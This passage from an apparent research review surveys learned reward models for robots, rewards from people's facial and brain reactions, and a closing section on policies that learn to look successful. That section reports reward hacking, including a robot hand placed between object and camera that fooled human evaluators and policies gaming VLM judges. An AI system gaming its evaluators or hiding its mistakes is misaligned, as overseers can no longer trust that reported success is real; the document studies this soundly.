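| With comparisons and failed recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

All three versions follow successful videos almost equally well, but the version trained on progress alone orders only about 66% of pairs correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. It also gives failures nearly the same final reward as successes.

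Comparisons with rewound videos and with other tasks produced more than two thirds of the improvement in ranking, before the model was trained on any failed recordings. Failed recordings mattered more in a smaller experiment in simulation, where comparisons raised the ranking score from 0.63 to 0.74 and adding 1,929 failures raised it to 0.92. Those failures came from the same simulator as the test, which suggests that real failures help most when they resemble the ones the model will evaluate.

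Liang and colleagues show that comparisons improve the progress score, even though the two have separate outputs. Both outputs share the large network underneath, and Liang and colleagues suggest that comparing attempts gives this network a more orderly representation of how good an attempt is, but they do not test this explanation.

Training on failures did not work for every model. Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on RoboFAC, a set of about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections. After full fine-tuning, ordinary Qwen3-VL reached a ranking score of only 0.10, while Robometer rose from 0.44 to 0.80. A few thousand failures therefore seem to help mainly a model that has already learned to compare attempts on a much larger scale.

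### Robometer against RoboReward

On the 976 recordings, the 4B version of RoboReward had a ranking score of 0.50 and the 8B version 0.47. Robometer scored 0.55 when Liang and colleagues trained it on RoboReward's data and 0.64 when they trained it on the full million recordings, so the larger dataset explains more of its lead than the method does. The measure also somewhat disadvantages RoboReward, because a model with only five possible scores will often give two attempts the same one, and a tie adds nothing to $\tau_a$.

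Liang and colleagues then had a real robot arm practise picking and placing with each reward model. The starting policy succeeded in 20% of trials. After 10,000 steps, which took at most 45 minutes, it succeeded in 85% with Robometer and 55% with the 4B version of RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. According to Liang and colleagues, RoboReward often gave the top score for handling the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

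In these runs the reward model also decided when an attempt or a stage was complete, and people only put the objects back. This suits Robometer, which has an output for success at every frame, better than RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues designed to score an attempt once, after it has finished. The comparison also leaves out the 8B version of RoboReward, which has a much lower error on RoboReward's own benchmark. The results are good evidence that Robometer can run a practice session with almost no human help, but weaker evidence about which training data is better.

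Policies for another type of robot arm, which was absent from Robometer's training data, learned from a fixed mixture of good and clumsy recordings. On average, they succeeded 2.4 times as often with Robometer's reward as with the best alternative.

### Reward models without recorded failures

Two other projects train large reward models without collecting failures. Wu and colleagues took videos of successful attempts or demonstrations from 24 datasets, sampled 11 evenly spaced frames from each, and used the order of the frames as the label. They trained three versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on these frames. One estimates progress in steps of 0.1, another predicts whether the task is complete, and the third predicts which of two frames is closer to the goal.

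Training improved the progress estimates but barely changed how accurately the model judged whether a task was complete, at 69.4% compared with 69.2% for the ordinary model. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary model already being able to recognise goals. Someone who thinks failures are essential would expect the same result, because frames from successful videos contain few convincing examples of a task gone wrong.

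The policies trained with these reward models are harder to reconcile with the view that a reward model must be trained on failures. In simulated tasks, a policy practised for about 768,000 steps with rewards from different models, each queried every ten steps.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
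| Progress model of Wu and colleagues | 58.9% |
| Simulator's true reward | 60.7% |

The model trained without failures did better than both models trained with them, and practice with RoboReward made the policy slightly worse. However, the differences are small. Even the true reward added only five points, so it is hard to tell good reward models from mediocre ones. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, and repeated evaluations of that policy typically varied by one to three points. As in the previous comparison, RoboReward had to score unfinished attempts. The result is a reason to doubt that recorded failures are always necessary, but it does not show that they are useless.

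Wu and colleagues also used their progress model on real robots, to choose which of 60 recorded attempts per task a policy should imitate. Success rose on all four tasks, for example from 46.7% to 61.7% for opening a drawer. When the ordinary Qwen3-VL chose the recordings, success at opening the drawer fell to 18.3%, but success at pulling a tissue from a box was 95.0%, slightly higher than the 88.3% achieved with the trained model's choices.

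Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, get examples of lost progress by comparing two moments of a successful recording in either order. People first mark the key moments, such as the grip and the release, and each segment between them counts for an equal share of progress. The model then receives a "before" and an "after" view and predicts a *hop*. If progress goes from $\Phi_p$ to $\Phi_q$, the hop is

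$$\mathcal{H} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\Phi_q - \Phi_p}{1 - \Phi_p} & \text{if progress has risen} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\Phi_q - \Phi_p}{\Phi_p} & \text{if it has fallen.} \end{cases}$$

Going from 0.4 to 0.7 covers half of the remaining distance, so the hop is 0.5. Going from 0.7 back to 0.4 loses three sevenths of what the robot had achieved, so the hop is −0.43. However many hops are accumulated, the estimate stays between 0 and 1. The model estimates progress in three ways, comparing the current view with the previous one, with the start and with a picture of the goal, and then averages the results. An optional version largely ignores an update if the start and goal estimates disagree, because they tend to diverge in unfamiliar situations.

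The reward also guards against a policy that hovers near the goal. If a robot simply earned each increase in progress, its total return with discount $\gamma$ would be

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t(\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t) = -\Phi_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1}\Phi_t,$$

and the last term pays the robot for remaining at high progress without finishing. Tan and colleagues therefore use

$$r_t = r_{\text{gold}} + \gamma\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t,$$

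where $r_{\text{gold}}$ is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that stays at 0.8 now loses 0.008 per step. The progress terms add up to $-\Phi_0$ whatever the policy does, so they can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. But the guarantee is only as good as $r_{\text{gold}}$, and the same model decides completion, by checking whether its own estimate has reached 0.95. A failed attempt that scores 0.96 still earns the full bonus.

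On eight real tasks, including fitting a square block and completing an electrical circuit, policies trained this way succeeded in 95.2% of trials after about 150 practice attempts. A system rewarded only on completion reached 68.0%. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward model on one demonstration of each task. In a test on three of the tasks, leaving out that demonstration lowered success from 85.0% to 63.2%, because the model sometimes rewarded bad movements and penalised good ones. Using the plain increase in progress as the reward lowered success to 41.3%.

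### Real failures, better cameras or better checks

Made-up failures and comparisons may work well enough that researchers don't need to collect real failures. Tian and colleagues tested this by giving GVL examples of bad behaviour in its prompt, without further training. Written descriptions of typical failures, drawn from RoboArena evaluators' comments, made almost no difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where a missed grip is easy to see. On pouring and tool use, accuracy improved by about 10%, but only when the prompt also contained a reward for every moment of a failed attempt.

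Nobody had such rewards, so the program generated them. It had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference between the two. The model learned from one of its own better answers, which a person had indirectly selected. The examples also came from the same tasks as the test. The experiment shows that seeing real failures of a task helps a model judge that task, but a robot starting on a new task has no failures to use as examples.

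Tian and colleagues argue that VLMs used as reward models still need to be trained on failures, even if they have already seen plenty of accident videos on the web, because those videos rarely show robots and carry no human rating of how bad the behaviour was. The low scores of GVL, which runs on such a VLM, are consistent with this.

Critics also suspect that reward models lack the right sensors, since a camera can't register force, sound or touch. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged the same attempts accurately without feeling the forces. This is a fair answer for the mistakes in their test, but not for all mistakes. When Tan and colleagues had models sort 180 real attempts into successes, partial successes and failures, Robo-Dopamine was right 83.9% of the time with one camera, the same as GPT-5, a general model, and 92.8% with several. Its whole advantage over GPT-5 in that test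 came from the extra cameras. Liang and colleagues expect Robometer to miss a weak grip until the object visibly slips.

Others would have the model estimate its uncertainty and withhold reward when that uncertainty is high, as PROGRESSOR does. Still others would replace learned rewards with formal rules that a program can check. Tian and colleagues point out that without failures, nobody can measure how often a model that estimates its uncertainty still accepts a failure as a success. They are more sympathetic to formal rules, which are easier to debug, but note that it has been hard to write rules that cover the variety of the real world.

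### Human judgement in the training data

These models spare people from scoring each practice attempt, but their training data contains a great deal of human judgement. Operators chose which demonstrations to keep. RoboArena's evaluators scored all 9,337 attempts that Lee and colleagues used for training, validation and testing. But GPT-5 mini judges the made-up failures in RoboReward's training set, and people check its judgements only in the test set.

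Liang and colleagues needed no new preference labels, but they relied on earlier teams' records of which attempts failed. They also inspected ten recordings from each source to find out when the task was finished, because operators often leave the camera running. Tan and colleagues used the most annotation of the four projects, with people marking key moments in a collection of over 100,000 recordings. Most of this work is done once and serves every later task, but Robo-Dopamine needs a new demonstration whenever the task changes.

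## The view that people's involuntary reactions should be the signal

Some researchers want to record people's involuntary reactions to robots and turn them into a reward. People frown when an arm drops a cup, lean in when it hesitates, and show a characteristic change in brain activity when they see it make a mistake. Reward models trained on failures, by contrast, depend on people who deliberately score attempts, as RoboArena's evaluators do.

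The main argument for this view is that good behaviour often depends on what people want, which can be hard to put into a formula or an instruction. An arm that passes a centimetre from a glass takes a short path and hits nothing, but Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) point out in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that people usually prefer a wider margin, even if the movement takes longer. People may also object to things the designers intended. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway, and some customers thought it was making a mistake when it gripped a cup tightly or took two cups at once. The designers had programmed both actions, so a success detector built to their specification would have accepted them.

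The other argument is that reactions take no extra effort, because people produce them anyway. Deliberate comparison is slow. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), comparing 2,000 pairs of two-second driving clips took three people about ten hours.

### Reading rewards from faces

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues proposed a general two-stage method. A network first learns what people's reactions mean from how they react while watching a task whose true reward is known. It then interprets reactions to a task whose reward is unknown.

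For the first stage, 17 people, mostly computer science students, each watched three rounds of a simple game called Robotaxi. A bus drove around an 8-by-8 grid, earning 6 points for picking up a passenger and losing 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Cui and colleagues designed it to head often for the wrong objects. To make the viewers care, they gave each of them $12 in poker chips and added or removed chips according to the bus's score. They told the viewers only that their reactions were being recorded for research. In earlier studies, researchers had asked people to teach an agent with their facial expressions, which made the feedback deliberate.

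Six of the researchers then tested whether a person could read these reactions. They watched the recordings with the game's objects disguised and tried to rank the three objects by reward. Their average rank correlation with the true order was only 0.21. Individual scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.57, so the faces contained some information, but not everyone could use it.

The network's input comes from OpenFace, a program that measures facial muscle movements and head position in each video frame. The network takes a short stretch of these measurements and outputs a probability for each of the three rewards. It receives no information about the game, so it can in principle interpret reactions to a different task.

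One reaction is weak evidence, so the program combines many. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three objects. If $m$ is one of these assignments, $o_i$ is the object in event $i$ and $x_i$ is the viewer's reaction, then

$$P(m \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \propto P(m) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P\big(m(o_i) \mid x_i\big),$$

where $m(o_i)$ is the reward that $m$ gives to that object. Suppose all six assignments start at 1/6, the bus hits a parked car, and the network reads the viewer's face as 20% likely to mean +6, 30% likely to mean −1 and 50% likely to mean −5. The two assignments in which a parked car costs 5 points rise to 25% each. The two in which it costs 1 point fall to 15% each, and the two in which it earns 6 points fall to 10% each. Further collisions and pickups sharpen the estimate.

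Cui and colleagues' method ranked the objects significantly better than guessing on rounds held back from training. However, they could not train networks to predict finer judgements from faces, such as whether each action was the best available. The networks memorised the training data and did no better on new data than a constant guess. Reactions therefore seemed to show when something important happened, but not how good the movements in between were.

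In the live test, the bus updated its estimate from a viewer's face as it drove and followed the policy that suited the most probable assignment. Because of the pandemic, the viewers were ten unpaid friends of the researchers, watching at home. The bus scored better than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, the assignment it rated most probable at the end led to the best behaviour. This is encouraging for an informal test with new people, but choosing among six assignments is much easier than learning to control an arm.

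The last test used a real robot arm that sorted cans into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original viewers each watched seven short recordings or runs of preset movements, in which a correct can earned 2 points and any other object lost 1. Cui and colleagues adapted the network to score how positive a reaction looked, then averaged the scores over each movement and across viewers. Ranking eight movements by these averages gave a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true rewards. The network had learned from faces only in the bus game, so this is evidence that what it learns from reactions to one task can transfer to another, although the arm did not learn from the scores.

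### Brain responses to a perceived mistake

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages through electrodes on the scalp. When a person sees something go wrong, the voltages change in a typical pattern called an *error-related potential* (ErrP). Other brain activity makes a single ErrP hard to pick out, so researchers train a network called a decoder to estimate the probability that a recording contains an ErrP.

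Kim and colleagues used such a decoder to reward a simulated arm. The arm had to pick up a can and carry it to a goal without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. The brain recordings came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot, which sometimes did something unexpected. For each person, the researchers trained a decoder on the other 11, using two-second recordings from 32 electrodes. Most of the decoders were 70% to 90% accurate, though some were barely better than chance. If $p_t$ is the decoder's probability of an error at step $t$, the brain-based reward is

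$$r_t^{\text{ErrP}} = 1 - p_t.$$

The program combined this with a sparse reward for success and a penalty for collisions. Kim and colleagues compared the combined reward with the sparse reward alone and with a hand-made reward that also measured how closely the arm followed an ideal path. Each policy trained for 150,000 steps, with five runs per person and type of reward. The table shows average success rates in each third of training.

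| Reward | First third | Middle third | Final third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| With brain-based reward | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| With hand-made path reward | 6% | 25% | 54% |

Kim and colleagues describe the brain-based and hand-made rewards as comparable, but the final gap is 15 percentage points. Results for both also varied widely, with standard deviations of around 40 points. The master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) reports the same experiment and results, so it is not independent support.

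Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same dataset for a second experiment with a simulated arm among obstacles. Their reward was

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{env}} + \alpha\,(0.5 - p_t),$$

where $r_t^{\text{env}}$ is the sparse reward and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the brain signal. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a step that the decoder rates as 90% likely to be an error loses 0.12, and one that it rates at 20% gains 0.09. The success rate was 22% without the brain signal, 37% with $\alpha = 0.3$ and only 14% with $\alpha = 0.5$. At the highest weight the arm also had the fewest collisions, and the researchers think that the signal had made it too cautious.

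In the first experiment, by contrast, a weight of 0.7, the heaviest of the three, worked best. The formulas $1 - p_t$ and $0.5 - p_t$ differ only by a constant, which does not change the best behaviour if all attempts last equally long. The right weight therefore seems to depend on other details of the task or training, and an engineer would have to find it by trial and error.

A more serious problem is that nobody watched the simulated arm. The program replayed recordings of people watching a different robot, and neither team explains how it matched the recordings to the arm's movements. If their order was unrelated to the movements, the reward carried no information about them. If the simulator chose "error" recordings when the arm made a mistake, it already contained a rule for recognising mistakes. In that case, the experiments show that a policy can learn from a noisy decoder, but not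 that a person's brain can supply a judgement the designers had not already written down.

Live experiments would avoid this problem. Zhuang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which live ErrPs helped agents learn simple navigation games, but object that this method requires someone to keep wearing the electrodes.

### Predicting the response from images

Zhuang and colleagues therefore record brain activity once and train a network to predict it from images. They recruited 32 people to drive in a virtual-reality simulator and analysed data from 20, excluding the others because of motion sickness or lack of engagement. In the main task, the car ahead braked suddenly every four to seven seconds. About 300 to 500 milliseconds after it braked, the drivers' EEG showed a peak called the P3, which is common after surprising events. The peak was larger when the driver had to brake than when software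 braked.

The network predicts whether a scene would produce a large response, and was right 82% of the time on a balanced dataset. A simulated car was then trained with this prediction as a penalty. A scene with a predicted probability of 0.9 subtracted 0.9 points, while a collision subtracted 100. Other terms penalised stopping and rewarded a good following distance. The table shows driving scores out of 100, averaged over five training runs. The scores combine distance covered with a penalty for collisions.

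| Training signal | Sudden braking | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 16 | 45 |
| With a model of 2,000 human comparisons | 66 | 49 |
| With predicted brain response | 79 | 57 |

The improvement over the ordinary reward in the braking task is large. The lead over human comparisons is less certain, because the scores for both methods varied by more than 30 points between runs.

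This approach removes the need for electrodes in practice, but it changes what the signal means. The drivers were responding to another car's braking, not to a mistake by the car that later learned from them. Penalizing such moments teaches the car to avoid demanding situations, which is sensible in traffic but would be less useful for a robot that has to do a demanding task well. The network also covers only the situations in its training data, and a policy could exploit its errors, as it can with a fixed success classifier.

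### Voice, gesture and gaze

Researchers can record other reactions, such as gaze, tone of voice, head movements and posture, without electrodes. According to a review cited in *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of reactions to failures by a medical robot, these cues can reveal a failure before anyone complains aloud.

*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a system that monitors a person's speech and facial movements while they work with a robot arm. It flags a possible error if the person's face suggests one for more than half of a four-second window, or if the person makes a remark that suggests one, such as "you missed it". The arm must also have moved within the past three seconds, which rules out some unrelated reactions. When the system flags an error, the arm pauses and asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If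 the person says that nothing is wrong, the system temporarily becomes less sensitive.

In a study with 28 people, half used this system and half had to report errors themselves. The system detected errors faster, and people rated it more favourably. It also worked on a packing task, although its facial model had trained only on reactions to assembly. But it corrected errors with preprogrammed movements and did not train a policy. Answering its yes-or-no questions is also a form of manual labelling, even if it takes little effort.

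Speech can contain more information than whether the robot made a mistake. In the coffee study, Stiber and colleagues found that people gave extra information about 58% of the robot's errors, for example by suggesting that it had not pressed hard enough to puncture a capsule. People also physically helped the robot after 44% of errors. A reward reduces all of this to one number, whereas a robot that could interpret such remarks might be able to identify what to change.

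Gaze is useful mainly for working out what a reaction is about. Zhuang and colleagues used eye tracking to discard recordings in which the driver was not looking at the car ahead. Stiber and colleagues suggest using gaze to decide whether a smile or a frown is related to the robot.

### Reactions depend on attention and expectation

The coffee robot is the best test of how people react outside a laboratory. It served 49 people over about three weeks without an experimenter present. People reacted to 42 of its 43 errors, which supports the claim that they respond without being asked. But the first reaction came 18.8 seconds after the error on average, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds. A robot that makes ten movements a second would have made almost 190 by then, so it would be hard to know which to penalise. A fixed correction for the delay would not help much, because the delay varies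 widely.

Many reactions also had nothing to do with errors. People smiled at 60% of errors, but they also smiled during 62% of interactions at moments when nothing had gone wrong. They reacted to friends, passers-by and their phones. Cui and colleagues had already found that smiles did not reliably follow either good or bad events in the bus game, although several earlier methods had treated every smile as approval. Grimaces were more informative because they never occurred outside errors, but they followed only 21% of the coffee robot's errors, so a system that relied on them alone would miss most mistakes.

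Defenders of this approach reply that a program can remove much of the noise by using context, such as whether the robot was moving, where the person was looking and whether several people reacted together. Groups produced far more irrelevant speech than people on their own, but they also gave extra information about 96% of errors, compared with 15% for single users. Stiber and colleagues add that a remark that doesn't help detect an error may still help the robot recover from it.

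Even with context, a reaction's meaning can change while the robot learns, because it reflects the difference between what people expected and what they saw. Some returning customers who had seen the coffee robot fail reacted when it succeeded, and one said "oh it worked this time". Others looked at their phones or walked away. A robot might therefore get strong reactions to its first few mistakes and almost none once its users expect them. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for such changes.

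A reaction also records only what the observer noticed. Someone who asked a robot to open the middle drawer would probably notice if it opened the upper one, which is an advantage over a reward model that ignores the word "middle". But observers won't wince at a plug that only looks fully inserted. A robot rewarded whenever people show no sign of seeing an error can gain by hiding its mistakes as well as by avoiding them. People who are deliberately judging a robot can also be fooled, as happened when a simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object. The problem may be worse with involuntary reactions, because the observer is often not trying to judge the robot.

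### Calibration and privacy

People differ in how they react, so a decoder that works for one person may not work for another. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) describes an earlier system for detecting a robot's failures that worked less well with unfamiliar users. Recording each new user's reactions to known errors would help, but this extra work would offset some of the effort the method is meant to save.

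The brain-signal experiments offer some evidence that a decoder can work on new people. Each decoder was tested on a person whose data it had not been trained on, and most still reached at least 70% accuracy. However, all 12 people were in the same study and used the same equipment. Cui and colleagues expect a general model to be useful and personal training to improve it. They also warn that a general model may work badly for groups missing from its training data. Their own data came mostly from students with an average age of 20.

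Better data would do less to address the privacy objection. A robot cannot predict when someone will react, so it has to film people's faces the whole time it works. The recordings could also show how people respond to a conversation or a news report. Cui and colleagues warn that a company could use their method without consent to infer people's beliefs from their reactions to political messages, or to make advertising more persuasive. They also point out that people who know a robot is learning from their faces could fake reactions to manipulate it, which might be dangerous in places such as hospitals.

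Researchers can get consent in a study. The coffee robot recorded only people who stepped over a taped line, and the researchers kept only the recordings of those who agreed in writing. Visitors to a home with a household robot would have no such line to stay behind. Training a model once on volunteers, as Zhuang and colleagues do, would remove the need to record visitors. But the robot would learn what typically surprises the volunteers, and could no longer adapt to the preferences of the people in the home.

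## The dispute over whether robots learn to look successful

People can misjudge a robot even when their only job is to watch it. A policy trained on human or model judgements may learn behaviour that scores well without completing the task. Researchers broadly accept that this happens, but disagree about how common it is and whether better judges, more cameras, other types of sensor or different training data would prevent it.

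### The hand in front of the camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs without giving them the true reward. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. From these choices, a network learned to predict a reward for every step, and the policy trained to increase that reward. The network used the same comparison rule as RL-VLM-F, except that it added up the predicted reward over a whole clip. With 700 comparisons per task, policies for eight simulated robot tasks did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward.

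OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it moved its hand between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators mistook this for a real grasp, so training reinforced it.

A single camera made the mistake possible because an image records the direction of a point but not its distance. In the simplest model of a camera, a point $X$ to the side, $Y$ up and $Z$ away appears in the image at

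$$(u, v) = \left(\frac{fX}{Z}, \frac{fY}{Z}\right),$$

where $f$ depends on the lens. A fingertip at (5, 10, 50) cm and an object at (10, 20, 100) cm both appear at $(0.1f, 0.2f)$. They are half a metre apart, yet they overlap on the screen. Hovering in the right line of sight is also much easier than closing the fingers around something, so a policy will probably find it first.

OpenAI's researchers drew thick white lines in the scene instead of adding a second camera, which helped the evaluators estimate depth. They wrote in their post that the lines dealt with the problem, but they gave no figures.

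As another safeguard, Christiano and colleagues kept asking people for comparisons while the policy practised. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the network captured only part of the true reward. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely. Fresh comparisons correct errors in predicting people's judgements, much as VICE corrects a success classifier by adding the policy's latest states to the classifier's examples of failure. They would not have helped with the hand, because the evaluators themselves were mistaken and would have kept preferring the false grasp.

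### Why false positives did more harm in games

A reward model can reward failures or overlook successes. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested which error does more damage. They used reinforcement learning to train programs to play three games: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires long sequences of precise moves; Minigrid, in which the player has to visit objects in a given order; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. The programs earned a true reward, which came rarely, and an extra reward from a vision-language model (VLM) that compared their behaviour with an expert's written instructions.

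The VLM compared embeddings by the angle between them, as Rocamonde and colleagues did with CLIP. Huang and colleagues found that this measure doesn't reliably distinguish instructions that share most of their words. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" have similar embeddings but require different actions. An attempt could also score well if it completed only half of a two-part instruction or did the parts in the wrong order. In Montezuma's Revenge, players received reward for falling off cliffs.

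Huang and colleagues tested the two kinds of error separately by building a reward from the correct answers and damaging it in two ways. One version left out some of the rewards for reaching subgoals. The other kept all of these rewards but added a one-off reward of 0.1 in wrong places that covered a chosen percentage of the map. Scores fell further with the false rewards than with the missing ones.

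This comparison is not quite fair, because one percentage refers to the places that deserve a reward and the other to the whole map. Suppose a map has 1,000 places, ten of which are subgoals worth 1 point each. Damage of 10% would remove 1 point of deserved reward or add 10 points of undeserved reward.

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the difference. If the only true reward is 1 point for reaching a goal $N$ steps away, the value of the present state is $\gamma^N$. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.99$ and that the VLM credits the player with part of the task it has not done. The goal then appears to be 20 steps away, which gives a value of 0.82. If the player actually has to go back and needs 70 steps, the correct value is 0.49. An overestimate like this leads the policy toward a state that is worse than it seems. Huang and colleagues prove that such overestimates raise an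 upper bound on how far a policy can fall short of the best one, while missed rewards do not change it. A higher bound means that the policy could do worse, but not that it necessarily will.

Their remedy, BiMI, pays less often. The reward for an instruction is

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[s \ge q] - f,\; 0\big),$$

where $s$ is the VLM's similarity score, $q$ is a threshold set from correct examples, and $\mathbf{1}[s \ge q]$ is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The number $f$ is the share of steps on which the previous policy reached the threshold. An instruction that seemed fulfilled on 5% of steps pays 0.95, and one that seemed fulfilled on 60% pays only 0.40, since a reward that comes so easily is probably wrong. The player can earn it only once.

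The table gives scores for one of the two VLM rewards that Huang and colleagues tested; scores for the other followed a similar pattern. The "novelty bonus" rewards a player for reaching unfamiliar situations and uses no VLM.

| Added to the true reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| VLM reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
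| VLM reward with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| VLM reward with BiMI, and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The unmodified VLM reward was worse than no extra reward in all three games. BiMI tripled the score in Minigrid but lowered it in Crafter, where players did best without any VLM. Compared with the novelty bonus alone, the corrected VLM reward clearly improved results only in Montezuma's Revenge.

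None of these experiments involved a robot. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks may exaggerate the harm of false positives because true rewards are very rare in them, and that some reward for partial success can help exploration. Their players could still learn from the true reward when the VLM missed a success. Missed successes should do more harm to a robot whose only reward comes from the VLM.

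Both errors occur with real robots. Lee and colleagues give examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the robotics model they compared with RoboReward. The Gemini model gave the top score of 5 to an attempt that ended with the toy monkey held above the towel, and a 2 to an attempt in which the robot pulled the drawer open.

### Forty tasks with a model as the only judge

Schroeder and colleagues built SOLE-R1 to be the only source of reward for a robot that starts with random movements. It is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. At each step, the model receives the instruction, the first frame of the attempt, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate. It describes what has changed, whether the change helps, and what remains to be done. It then gives a progress score $p_t$ between −100 and 100, and the reward is

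$$r_t = \psi \,\text{clip}(p_t, -c, c).$$

The clip function limits scores to between $-c$ and $c$, and $\psi$ scales them. With $\psi = 0.01$ and $c = 100$, a score of 60 gives a reward of 0.6. If the model scores only some of the steps, the program fills in the rest by linear interpolation.

The robot earns this reward at each step for its current level of progress, not for any increase. A robot that stays at 80 therefore keeps collecting 0.8, which gives it an incentive to hover near the goal. Tan and colleagues designed Robo-Dopamine to remove that incentive. Schroeder and colleagues also tried a formula of that kind but found the simpler one sufficient.

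Most of the work went into the training data. In a simulator, the program took expert demonstrations and inserted random movements at various points, after which the robot either failed or recovered. It spread the failures evenly over the stages of a task. For a drawer, the recordings included equal shares in which the arm never approached it, approached it, touched it, began to move it and finished. The simulator also supplied exact distances. If $d^{\text{grip}}_t$ is the distance from gripper to object and $d^{\text{goal}}_t$ the distance from object to goal, the progress label $v_t$ is

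$$y_t = (1-\beta)\,d^{\text{grip}}_t + \beta\, d^{\text{goal}}_t, \qquad v_t = \frac{y_{\max} - y_t}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}.$$

If $\beta = 0.5$ and a gripper starts 20 cm from a cup that is 40 cm from its goal, $y$ starts at 30, falls to 20 when the gripper reaches the cup and ends at 0. Reaching the cup therefore counts as a third of the task. Because the maximum and minimum come from the same recording, the formula, taken literally, also gives a 1 to the best moment of a failed attempt. This is a weakness in labels meant to discourage false positives.

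Real videos from Open X have no exact distances, so Schroeder and colleagues used frame order as the label and reversed some stretches to imitate lost progress, as ReWiND does. They used templates and other VLMs to write the reasoning, producing 1.2 million examples from about 41,000 videos. They also added general exercises about space and time, such as judging which object is closer or spotting the difference between two images.

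In the first stage of training, the model learned to reproduce the reasoning and the score. But the score is only a few tokens in a long answer, so this stage put little weight on getting it right. The second stage used reinforcement learning, with rewards of up to 1.5 points for an accurate score and 0.5 for the correct format. This stage raised the success of the robot policies that were later trained on the model's rewards.

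The test covered 40 tasks in four sets of simulations and on a real arm. Policies received no demonstrations, no success labels and no true reward. With SOLE-R1, they reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks, compared with 7 tasks with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini. Reward models that score video without written reasoning did worse. Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND exceeded 40% success on four tasks in one simulator, but rewards of this type otherwise produced almost no success. An attempt counted as successful if it met the success condition at any moment, so lifting a can and then dropping it counted.

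The comparison puts the other models at a disadvantage in some respects. Earlier tests of Robometer and RoboReward on real arms used policies that could already do part of the job. GPT-5 and Gemini received only the current and previous images from an outside camera, while SOLE-R1 also received the wrist camera's images and the first frame. Schroeder and colleagues chose the two-image input for GPT-5 and Gemini because they did best with it on ten simple tasks. Stronger general models have since appeared.

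The real-robot results are the least certain. The five tasks were touching a strawberry among other objects, pushing a can to a cube, picking up a can, opening a drawer and closing a drawer. Schroeder and colleagues trained each policy with one random seed, compared with three per task in simulation. They typically tested each real-robot policy in ten attempts. A policy that succeeds in five of ten attempts could have an underlying success rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%, even before allowing for differences between training runs.

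### Exploited rewards and weak rewards

A policy can fail in two ways under a learned reward. In reward hacking, perceived success is high and true success is low. In what Schroeder and colleagues call a *signal-limited* failure, both are low because the reward is too flat or noisy to guide the policy towards the goal. The robot may hover near an object or repeatedly tap a handle while its score barely changes.

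Policies trained on rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly through reward hacking, while most failures with SOLE-R1 were signal-limited. GPT-5's policies fell short of 50% success on 33 of the 40 tasks, so reward hacking must have been common, but Schroeder and colleagues plot perceived and true success without listing the values for each task. Perceived success also uses the highest score in each attempt, so a single misjudged frame can inflate it.

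They then manually reviewed 100 attempts from all the methods and assigned each failure to its main cause. The table shows the share of each model's failures attributed to each cause.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Unclear state of an object in an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
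| Relying on signs that usually accompany success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
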